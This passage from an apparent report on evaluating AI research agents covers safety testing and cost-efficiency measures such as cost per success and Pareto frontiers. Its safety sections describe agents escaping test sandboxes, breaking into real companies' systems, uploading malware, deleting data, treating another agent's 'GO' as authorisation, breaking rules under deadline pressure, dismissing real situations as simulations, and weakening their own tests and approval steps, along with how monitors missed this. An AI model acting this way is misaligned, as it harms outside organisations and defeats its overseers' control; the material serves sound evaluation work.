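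These rates apply to tasks that were impossible within the rules, and nobody knows how often agents face such tasks in practice. They are probably fairly common in research, where a dataset may turn out to be private or an experiment may need more computing power than the project has. An evaluation should therefore include some projects that an agent cannot complete with the access it has, and give full credit for stopping and saying so.

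The evaluation should also test whether the agent still obeys its limits late in a long run. When Anthropic replayed part of a Mythos 5 run and reminded the model which systems were off limits, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. A research agent may take thousands of steps after reading its instructions. Scaffolds also summarise old material when the model's context fills up, and the summary can leave out a safety instruction. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests for this.

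There is much less evidence about overspending. Kirgis and colleagues reported no spending beyond what they had authorised. In one real incident, an Anthropic model looked for money online to pay for a phone number it needed. A spending test should therefore also cover attempts to get money from elsewhere.

### Dangerous findings and inherited flaws

A research agent can reach a dangerous result from a harmless question, and then has to decide what to do with it. Tests of dangerous knowledge usually start with a harmful request instead. Ding and colleagues describe agents that design biology experiments and check their ideas in a laboratory, so this problem could soon matter outside computing. An evaluator could plant a harmless result in a project, mark it as sensitive, and see whether the agent publishes it, reports it privately or ignores it. None of the 40 benchmarks includes such a test.

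The closest real evidence of how agents treat dangerous results comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a security test found previously unknown software flaws and shared them with one another on an improvised message board. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. The agents' task was to exploit software, so the incident is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a dangerous result in an ordinary project.

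If another developer later trained a model on the copied data, that model might score well on the evaluation because it had memorized the answers. Research agents increasingly produce the data, code and training tasks used to build other models, so one agent's mistake can spread to systems that its own evaluation didn't cover.

To test how flawed training tasks can affect a model, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. This version attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while Anthropic's eight production models never did. Anthropic created the flaw on purpose, but a research agent could create one by accident if it designed a training task badly.

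A small flaw in data can have a large effect on the systems that use it. Li and colleagues describe an experiment where attackers added five texts to a database of millions, and systems that drew on it gave the attackers' chosen answer more than 90% of the time. Accidental errors would usually do less damage because they aren't designed to mislead. Checking the agent's output may still miss them, so an evaluator should also train a small model on that output and test how the model behaves.

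### Deadlines, budgets and impossible goals

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, put agents in situations where following a rule meant failing the task. In one, the user urgently needed to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m., but a rule prohibited air travel. The agent searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight as an exception. When the signs of urgency were absent, the agent explained that no permitted route existed and stopped.

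Jiang and Tang calculated the share of applicable rules that the agent followed at each step, then averaged over all steps. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's average fell from 71% to 55%, but the share of tasks in which it reached the goal rose from 61% to 69%. A benchmark that scored only completion would have shown an improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-following fell from 69% to 47%, and its success rate fell from 66% to 59%.

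Asking GPT-4o to review its own plan for violations did not help. Withholding signs of urgency from the planning component reduced the drop in rule-following from 22 to 13 points for Gemini, but only from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o.

All of these models are old, and none of the tasks was research. The high-pressure tasks created conflicts between rules and goals, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from urgency alone. For a research agent, a cleaner test would keep the question and rules the same and change only the deadline or budget. Evaluators should also vary their own instructions, because the evaluators' instructions may have led Kapoor and colleagues' agent to invent its phone number.

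Very hard goals can have a similar effect. In the test behind OpenAI's incident, none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that used more reasoning effort sometimes turned to riskier methods instead of giving up. Some agents already had the required answer but kept attacking because they thought the grader would also check how they had obtained it. The grader did not check this, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

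### When several agents share the work

Research agents often delegate, and each agent may assume that another has checked the facts or the permissions. In OpenAI's incident, for example, one agent noted that it should not run unauthorised code on a real company's systems and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part.

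Dividing the work among agents can also make a system easier to attack. In one comparison that Li and colleagues describe, which used a coding benchmark, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a team with a central coordinator. On another benchmark, for leaks of private information in agent teams, auditors who saw only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations, because much of the information leaked through messages between agents. An evaluator therefore needs the messages as well as the finished paper.

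An evaluator could measure diffused responsibility directly by giving a single agent and a team the same project with the same planted error. If the single agent catches the error more often, the team's structure probably caused the difference. The evaluator should count an error as caught only if an agent acts on it, since agents can notice a problem and carry on.

### When the test itself does harm

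Safety tests can be more dangerous than ordinary use. To find out what a model can do, evaluators often remove its usual safeguards, set it a very hard goal and let it run for a long time. If the test's isolation fails, there are few other protections to keep the model from reaching real systems.

This happened to Anthropic in four incidents. It disclosed three in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and found the fourth in August. In each, an outside partner had built an exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve secret information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

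Over seven runs lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours each, four different models gained access to real organisations' systems:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access details from one of them to enter a company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
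- An internal research model entered unrelated organisations' systems and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident and tried to end the task, but the stop command did not work. It tried seven more times, and during the run it also broke into an outside system.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had risked harm to finish the task. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no goals beyond the exercise.

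OpenAI's incident was larger. Agents in its test were supposed to work offline and separately, but all of them could reach an internal service for installing software. They used it to exchange messages and get onto the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers. An internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in July did not know how serious those signs were. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect the activity to its test until 20 July.

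### Isolation and live monitoring

These incidents suggest that evaluators should check a research agent's isolation themselves by trying to reach the outside world from inside the test, both before and during the run. Anthropic's instructions to the model described a closed network that did not exist. The incidents also suggest that evaluators should treat any service shared by several runs as part of the isolation boundary, since OpenAI's agents used a software installer to exchange messages.

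Complete isolation is rarely practical for research, because agents need papers, software and data from the web. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A sensible compromise is to let an agent read the web through a connection that the evaluator controls, and to require human approval before it uploads files, opens accounts or contacts anyone. The approval requirement makes the test less realistic, because an agent that must ask before renting a GPU or posting code works differently from one that can act freely.

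The agent also needs clear written limits. Anthropic's four exercises never stated which systems were off limits. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company's website in about 69% of replays. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. But written limits are not enough by themselves. OpenAI reports that in a UK AI Security Institute test that named several off-limits systems, models still went out of bounds 19 times. Two of these cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another laboratory's models.

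Giving an agent a working way to stop takes little effort and seems to help a lot. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay from the point where its original target had gone offline, the model quit within four turns. The shadow evaluations lacked this option. Research tests could offer it by accepting a report that the question cannot be answered with the available resources.

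Someone also has to watch the run as it happens and have the authority to stop it. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running on this test. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

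A monitor should not rely on the agent's explanation of its actions. When Anthropic tested its new reasoning monitors on the incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A classifier that checks each action before it happens would have blocked two of the three main incidents, including that one. Anthropic also built monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox. They catch these attempts reliably, but Anthropic designed them after the incidents.

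The log itself needs protection. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of OpenAI's incident, which found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some commands that differed from what the agent had run, though all the changes were small. The safest record comes from systems the agent cannot edit, like the service logs Ye and colleagues used.

Good logs also make it possible to search for harm afterwards, though preventing it is much better. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts, of which an automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found all four incidents and no others as serious.

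### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently from how it would in real use. The usual worry is that it behaves better, which makes the results look too good. Anthropic's re-enactments of its incidents suggest that a model can also behave worse when it suspects a test.

Anthropic ran each model 150 times in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it described the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

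The rate of harm in these tests is therefore the share of runs in which the model calls the situation fake, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it does harm. The newer models improved on both. If a model rarely thinks real projects are fake, its rate of harm in real use could be much lower than in the test. The automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates further.

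But models can also call a real situation fake. During the real incident, Mythos 5 described 72% of the responses it received as part of a simulation and clearly recognised only 1% as real. But when Anthropic showed the same responses one at a time to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% to be real.

A model's statements about its situation may not explain its actions either. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the malicious software, and made it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the change. Only an explicit statement that the system was real stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated target in 22% of replays.

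An evaluator therefore shouldn't discard harmful runs just because the model said they were fake, which may be an honest mistake or an excuse to continue. It is better to run the same project with different amounts of evidence that it is real, and to report how the model's behaviour changes. Logs from ordinary research projects can provide another check, because those projects are real.

### How the scaffold changes the result

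The scaffold can affect safety even more than it affects ability. After its incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during this kind of security test. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request) instead of the research set-up.

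If the model had compromised systems in 30% of runs with the research scaffold, a 100-fold reduction would lower the rate to 0.3%. OpenAI does not give the actual rates. It changed the scaffold and the system prompt together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Gertler and colleagues warn that the figure applies to one evaluation and does not show that the production scaffold makes models 100 times safer in general.

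Smaller changes can matter too. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark in which removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) from 59% to 3%. A safety score therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold and may not carry over to the same model in a different one.

This is especially a problem for research agents because many of them do not run in the developer's own product. A safety result from Claude Code, for example, might not have applied to the OpenClaw agents in the shadow evaluations. A laboratory deciding what access to grant needs a test with the scaffold, tools and permissions it plans to use. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards also needs a test with few protections, because some users will build scaffolds without them.

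Anyone who reports a safety result should record the exact model, its instructions and tools, what it can access, which actions need approval and how its subagents work. Gertler and colleagues would also record every important change during a run, because some agents can edit their own scaffolds. In their example, an agent first changes a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. Each change might look minor on its own, but together they leave the agent under much weaker controls than the evaluator approved.

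## How should the cost-efficiency of a research agent be measured?

The record of an agent's set-up should also include what its runs cost. A higher score can come from a better agent or from more spending, since an agent that attempts each problem several times and submits its most common answer will often beat one that tries once. Many benchmark papers don't report cost, so readers usually can't tell which happened.

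Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, measured this gap in May. They examined the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones that need no agent. A paper passed on cost if it reported token counts, a dollar figure or running time. None of the eight agent papers reported any of these for running a model. The SWE-bench paper, for instance, reported the GPU time for training one of its models but not the cost of running any model on the benchmark's 2,294 tasks.

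The true figure may be slightly better than none out of eight. One auditor scored each paper once, and for two of them, including MLE-bench, read only the abstract and the code repository's introduction. A more generous auditor might also have counted the rough number of model calls given in AgentBench. Records of individual runs often omit cost too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,604 public records from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. All of them included the running time, but only 45% included token counts and 15% a dollar cost.

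Two large projects record costs. One of them, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), ran nine models on nine benchmarks and logged the tokens and dollars used in all 21,730 runs. Higher spending often failed to improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. On a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, o4-mini matched GPT-5's score of 30% at about a fifth of the cost. On a web-browsing benchmark, two pairings of model and scaffold cost $171 and $1,577 but differed in accuracy by only two percentage points. Still, on six of the nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not hold for newer ones.

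In the other project, AstaBench, Ai2 found that GPT-5 mini in a simple scaffold scored 32% at $0.04 per problem, while the best agent scored 53% at more than ten times the cost. Two models with token prices 3 to 25 times lower than their rivals' still ended up costing twice as much per problem, because they took more steps or got stuck in loops. The wording of a task can also affect its cost. When Ai2 revised the instructions for two literature-search tasks, their cost roughly doubled.

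### What the bill should include

Both projects count mainly model usage, which is only one part of what a research group pays.

| Part of the bill | What to record | What happens if the total omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Input, output and cached tokens, with the price and date | Nobody can recalculate the cost when prices change |
| Experiments | GPU hours, laboratory measurements and paid software | An agent that wastes experiments looks cheap |
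| Clock time | Hours from the start to a usable result, including waiting | A slow agent looks as good as a fast one |
| Setup | Staff hours for accounts, tools and trial runs | A specialised agent looks cheaper than it is |
| Human review | Time spent on every output, including the rejected ones | An agent that produces many bad drafts looks efficient |
| Failed runs | The full cost of every attempt, including crashes | The cost of a lucky run looks typical |
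| Accepted errors | Share of bad outputs that pass review, and the damage they do | Careless work looks like a bargain |

Token counts need careful interpretation because an agent rereads its earlier work at almost every step. Providers charge less for this cached text, but it still accounted for 59% of the cost in the trial phase of *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), a study of sixteen agents.

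Failed runs can cost more than successful ones, because a stuck agent may continue until it reaches its spending limit. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed at $20 each, and the other half fail after reaching a $100 limit. Including the failed runs, each success costs $120, six times the cost of a successful run alone.

The amount of setup work per task depends on how often a group will use the agent. The eight hours of preparation for the iPhone app would be a lot for a single app, but spread over a hundred apps they would come to about five minutes each. Ai2 notes that its best agent needed much more engineering than a general-purpose one, and the cost per problem doesn't include that work.

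Clock time is hard to measure in a large evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of machines at once, which can trigger providers' rate limits and cause delays that an ordinary user would not experience. They therefore do not treat their timings as representative.

*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) argues for reporting computing, money, human time and risk separately because they are not interchangeable. A laboratory with idle GPUs and overworked staff might prefer an agent that runs twice as many experiments if it halves the review time. A single dollar total relies on prices for computing and staff time that may not match the laboratory's own. The total is still useful for a quick comparison, as long as readers can see the separate amounts and apply their own prices.

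### Why prices, tokens and energy give different rankings

Counting tokens avoids changing prices, but a token from one model can cost many times as much as a token from another. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific code, Anthropic's Fable produced about six times as many output tokens per task as OpenAI's Astra (85,700 against 13,900), but it cost only 2.2 times as much and took 1.8 times as long. Fable solved slightly more tasks, 67.1% against 63.1%. Whether that improvement justifies using Fable depends heavily on whether the reader compares tokens, money or time.

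Dollar cost is closer to what a buyer cares about, but it can change when the agent does not. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so the same run later cost a fifth as much. AstaBench therefore applies one fixed price list to all results, including old ones. This makes comparisons fair across dates, though the figure may no longer match what a buyer would pay. The price list includes discounts for cached text but not for slower service, which would suit research agents that work overnight.

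Comparing agents by energy use can give a third ranking. Ding and colleagues describe a study of four software-repair scaffolds in which the most energy-intensive used about nine times as much energy as the least. All four solved almost nothing, so most of the energy went on unproductive loops. List prices are a poor substitute for measuring energy because they can differ more than tenfold between providers. Energy use matters to a government planning electricity supply or a company short of power, though a buyer can usually ignore it.

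### Cost per success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine cost and success in one number. If a run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of runs needed for one success is 1/*p*, so

cost per success = *c* / *p*.

An agent that never succeeds has an infinite cost per success, however cheap its runs are. Erol and colleagues also include the cost of hiring a human expert, whom they assume to be almost always right. An agent saves money only if its cost per success is below the expert's.

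The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a success. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) provides a good test of both assumptions. It gave ten agents six research campaigns based on published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. In each campaign, the agent chooses which designs to measure over several rounds, with the total number of measurements fixed at between 30 and 384. To succeed, it must find enough good designs and deliver a model that predicts which unseen designs are good.

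Each agent made 18 attempts, three at each campaign. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 13 times at a total model cost of $190.22, or $14.63 per success. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded five times for $6.91, or $1.38 per success. Ten attempts by Luna would cost less than $4, while one by Astra costs nearly $11. If Luna's attempts were independent, at least one of the ten would succeed about 96% of the time (1 − (13/18)¹⁰), compared with 72% for Astra's single attempt.

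Repeating Luna's runs would probably work less well than this, because success depends on the campaign as well as on luck. At least six of the ten agents failed every attempt at a campaign to design a biological sensor. One of them was Claude Opus 5.5, which succeeded in 12 of its 15 attempts at the other campaigns. An agent's average success rate can therefore hide a problem that the agent would never solve. Erol and colleagues define cost per success for one problem at a time, which avoids this but requires repeated attempts at each problem.

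Someone would also have to identify which of Luna's attempts succeeded. The benchmark has hidden measurements to check them against, but a laboratory exploring a new material does not. Each attempt also needs its own set of measurements, which are free in the benchmark because it supplies recorded or simulated results. Astra would have the lower cost per success if measurements cost more than about $6 per attempt. An average attempt uses about 150 measurements, so that is roughly four cents each, and few real experiments are that cheap.

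### Adding review and mistakes

Human review can reverse a ranking in the same way. Suppose agent A costs $20 a run and succeeds 20% of the time, while agent B costs $60 and succeeds 50% of the time. Every output needs $150 of expert review. Reviewers accept all good outputs and 10% of bad ones, and each bad output they accept later costs $2,000 to fix.

| Cost per success | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
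| Runs only | $100 | $120 |
| Runs and review | $850 | $420 |
| Runs, review and accepted errors | $1,650 | $620 |

Agent A needs five runs per success on average. The five runs cost $100 and the five reviews cost $750. Four of the five outputs are bad, and 10% of those pass review, so each success comes with an average of 0.4 accepted errors, which cost $800. Agent B needs two runs and two reviews per success on average, and one of its two outputs is bad, so its accepted errors cost $200.

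The general formula is

cost per success = (*c* + *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *h*) / *p*,

where *r* is the cost of reviewing an output, *f* is the share of bad outputs that pass review, and *h* is the cost of each one that does.

If review caught every bad output, agent A would be cheaper than agent B only when a review cost less than about $7, the price of four minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. Checking a research paper takes much longer. Once the cost of bad outputs that pass review is included, B is cheaper even if review is free, at $320 per success against $900 for A. An agent with a low success rate is therefore cost-efficient mainly where checking is almost free and lets very few errors through, as with a proof checker or a thorough software test.

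The example assumes that both agents' mistakes are equally easy to spot, but a stronger agent might make more convincing ones. Even so, if 10% of A's bad outputs passed review, B would remain cheaper unless more than 60% of B's did. If the reviewer wrongly rejected some good outputs, both agents would cost more, because each would need more runs to produce a good output that was accepted.

The total also does not show what share of the accepted work is wrong. About 29% of A's outputs that pass review are wrong (0.4 out of 1.4), compared with 9% of B's (0.1 out of 1.1). A group can compare these shares even if it cannot estimate the $2,000 cost of an error.

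### Comparing agents at the same budget

A developer who claims to have a better method has to show that the improvement did not come from using more resources. The usual way is a budget-matched comparison, which gives both agents the same resources and compares the results. One can also set a target quality and compare the resources each agent uses to reach it.

Some apparent improvements disappear in such a test. Ding and colleagues cite a study of web agents with added modules for memory and reusable skills. Once the researchers counted the modules' hidden model calls, these agents rarely beat a plain agent with the same number of tokens. *AgentDiscover* (2026), which describes an agent that searches for better programs, sets most of its budgets by model spending. When it counts candidate programs, it includes those that crashed or ran out of time, so an agent cannot get extra attempts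 by failing.

The evaluator has to decide which resource to hold equal across agents. Wen and Liu fixed the number of measurements, which makes sense if laboratory time is scarce, but model spending still differed 28-fold between Luna and Astra. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, suggest using the resource that accounts for most of the work's cost. For physical experiments, that is the number of experiments. If checking an idea takes few resources, it may be the computing needed to generate ideas.

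A comparison at one budget can still mislead, because agents progress at different speeds. In *ScienceIDE*'s one-hour runs, Astra had solved 49.6% of tasks after ten minutes and Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes and finished slightly ahead. The ten-minute figures may not match the results of a ten-minute test, because an agent told it had less time might work differently. Evaluators who care about short budgets should therefore run tests at those budgets.

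The best remedy is to publish the whole curve of quality against spending. Yang and Cao plot the best result an agent has found after each evaluation, meaning each test of a candidate solution. If *R*(*n*) is the best score after *n* evaluations and the budget is *N*, they measure efficiency as

(*R*(1) + *R*(2) + … + *R*(*N*)) / *N*,

which is the average height of the curve. Of two agents that reach the same final score, the one that got there sooner does better.

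They used this measure to compare four search methods on twelve tasks, such as making a program run faster, with 500 evaluations per run. No method was the most efficient on every task. A method that kept only the most promising candidates often improved fastest at first, but methods that explored more widely often caught up with it or overtook it later.

The average height depends on where the evaluator stops, which is a weakness when measuring research. Suppose one agent scores 0 for its first 10 evaluations and 0.8 for the rest of the run. Another scores 0.2 for 90 evaluations, then makes a breakthrough and scores 0.9 from there on. Over 100 evaluations, their averages are 0.72 and 0.27. Over 1,000, the ranking reverses, with averages of 0.79 and 0.84. The curve would show that the first agent reaches a good score sooner and the second ends higher, so it should accompany any single number.

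### The Pareto frontier

When several agents differ in both cost and quality, an evaluator can at least rule out the ones that are worse value for everyone. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent does at least as well for less money or better for the same money. In Wen and Liu's results, five agents are on the frontier:

| Agent | Successes out of 18 | Total model cost | Cost per success |
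|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | $6.91 | $1.38 |
| Muse Wonder | 7 | $44.86 | $6.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | $51.57 | $6.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | about $173 | $14.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | $190.22 | $14.63 |

Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, are off the frontier because they cost three to four times as much as Luna and succeeded less often. One of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, also took 28 hours in total, compared with Luna's six.

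A buyer cannot choose among the five agents from the frontier alone. Luna has the lowest cost per success but fails at most of the work. Moving from Luna to Astra brings eight more successes for an extra $183, or about $23 each. The choice between them depends on whether an additional success is worth that $23, which is more than Astra's average of $14.63 per success. Small differences in the table mean little, since one more success could change the order of neighbouring agents.

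A user can also split tasks between agents, sending 30% to one and 70% to another, for example, so Kapoor and colleagues draw straight lines between agents. By this stricter standard, Muse Wonder would fall off Wen and Liu's frontier, because sending about 15% of the work to Luna and 85% to Terra would cost the same and succeed in about 42% of attempts instead of 39%.

Expensive agents often fail to reach the frontier. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the most expensive run reached it on only one of the nine benchmarks. The frontier also depends on the unit of cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars.

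### Safety as a limit

If safety is also averaged into the score, an agent can make up for dangerous behaviour by being cheap or accurate. With equal weights for accuracy, cost and safety, an agent that deletes someone's data in 3% of its runs loses only one point out of 100, and a three-point gain in accuracy cancels that loss.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) keeps safety out of its overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look excellent on average. It measures safety separately, by how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results, and treats any deterioration as a failure to meet a requirement.

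Guo and colleagues express the same idea as an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to get the most valuable work done within limits on cost, delay and risk. For a research agent, a practical version would be to maximise the safe success rate, subject to

- an average cost per project below a set budget,
- a rate of severe violations below a set limit, and
- a minimum coverage, meaning the share of assigned projects that the agent takes on.

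*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines the safe success rate as the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking a safety rule. This rate can differ greatly from the share of unsafe actions that a safeguard blocks. In one study the paper describes, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study in a narrow area, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most findings in their field as very low. The study still shows why a safeguard's cost should include the useful work it prevents.

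The safe success rate counts all failures equally, so it still needs a separate limit on severe violations. Kapoor and colleagues criticize web benchmarks for the same problem, since an agent that declines to answer scores the same as one that leaks a user's credit card details.

Without a minimum coverage requirement, an agent could look efficient by accepting only easy work. Suppose one agent attempts 100 projects at $60 each and completes 50 safely, for $120 per success. Another turns down 90 of them, attempts the remaining ten at the same cost each, and completes nine, for about $67 per success. The second agent costs less per success but completes less than a fifth as many projects. Projects that are impossible within the rules should not count towards coverage, because the requirement would then encourage agents to attempt them.

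Minor harms with a known dollar cost, such as $50 of wasted GPU time, can count toward the agent's total cost as accepted errors. The limit applies to harms whose cost nobody can estimate with any confidence, or that the research group has no right to accept on someone else's behalf.

### When research has no clear success

Every version of cost per success requires a definition of success, and open-ended research seldom has an obvious one. On AstaBench's end-to-end research projects, the best agents completed about 70% of the steps on average, but no agent completed every step in more than 5% of projects. If one agent had both figures, its cost per success would be about 14 times as high if only fully completed projects counted as if each project earned partial credit for its completed steps.

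Reporting the share of runs that reach each quality level, and dividing the cost of a run by that share, would be more informative than dividing the cost by an average quality score. Readers could then find the cost of a publishable paper or of a rough first look, depending on which they need. An average can mislead because two papers that score 2 out of 6 are not worth as much as one that scores 4, since neither may be worth reading. Counting only accepted papers as successes would give the two papers in the shadow evaluations an infinite cost per success, although one contained a minor finding that interested its grader.

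*Discovery Foundation Models* proposes dividing the gain in validated knowledge by total cost, but presents this as a conceptual measure, since there is no agreed unit of knowledge. It also suggests narrower measures, such as how many experiments an agent needs to rule out a wrong explanation, or how often it repeats experiments that cannot distinguish between two explanations. Evaluators could count these in a simulated problem where they know the true explanation. The counts would measure how well the agent investigates a question, but not whether it chooses questions worth asking.

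Rare, large discoveries are even harder to account for. An agent that costs $100 a run and makes a discovery worth $1 million once in every 1,000 runs would produce an average of $1,000 in value per run, ten times its cost. But an evaluator who ran it 100 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no discovery, and would then probably conclude that the agent was worthless. More runs would help, and so would a cheap way to recognise the discovery. OpenAI could tolerate its model failing on most of 4,000 mathematical problems partly because a proof checker could verify many of the successes. A biology laboratory, by contrast, would also have to investigate every failure that looked promising.

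Stopping early creates the opposite error by making an agent look cost-efficient. The agents in the original shadow evaluations left well over half of their model budgets unspent, but this did not mean they were efficient. *Discovery Foundation Models* warns that an agent can also appear economical by choosing trivial questions or abandoning difficult ones. Skipping checks saves money too, but in the materials study, all eight agents with checking procedures reproduced their headline value, compared with one of eight without them.

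Overspending is easier to prevent because an evaluator can set a limit, but the limit then affects the results. It constrained twelve of the sixteen agents in the materials study, so their results show what they could do with that amount of money, not what they could do in general. An agent that uses up its budget before writing anything, as GPT-5.6 Sol nearly did in the shadow rerun, may need better planning more than a larger budget.

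Evaluators can test whether an agent stopped too soon by giving it more time and money. The personality agent spent its extra day on a new method that failed, and another 12 hours did not improve the best ResearchGym runs, so those agents apparently lost little by stopping when they did. A human researcher might have made better use of the same remaining budget on the same unfinished project, and that comparison would show how much of the saving from stopping early was real.

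## How many runs does a claim need, and what do they cost?

A single genuine success shows that an agent can do a task. Showing that it usually succeeds takes five to a hundred runs, and showing that it almost never does harm takes hundreds or thousands. That many runs are affordable for short coding tasks, but can cost close to a million dollars for research projects with a $3,000 model budget each, like the shadow evaluations.

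### Can, usually and always

Showing that an agent can't do something costs much more than showing that it can. Kapoor and colleagues had to get only one app into the App Store to show that agents could do it. A failure is less informative, because if an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts, an evaluator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

For *k* attempts, evaluators call the chance of at least one success pass@*k* and the chance that all succeed pass^*k*. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

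pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ.

An agent with a 50% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 3% chance of succeeding in all five. An evaluator who has more than *k* runs can estimate both probabilities for *k* attempts by counting combinations. For example, ten runs make 45 pairs. If four of the runs succeeded, 30 pairs contain at least one success (67%) and six contain two (13%).

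The formulas can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved 88% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks fairly reliably and others almost never.

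An agent can also become less reliable while its best performance stays the same. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82.4% of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 70.4% on all three (pass^3). In a further test of three models, they caused up to 60% of tool calls to fail or stall. Pass@3 barely changed, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Someone who delegates a project would notice that drop, because research agents often encounter crashed machines and rate limits.

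To claim that an agent "usually" succeeds, an evaluator has to show that it succeeds more than half the time. Five successes in five runs are just enough, because they put the success rate above 55% with 95% confidence. Four successes in five runs put it only above 34%. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points after 25 runs and 10 points after 100. At $3,000 a run, 25 runs cost $75,000 and 100 runs cost $300,000.

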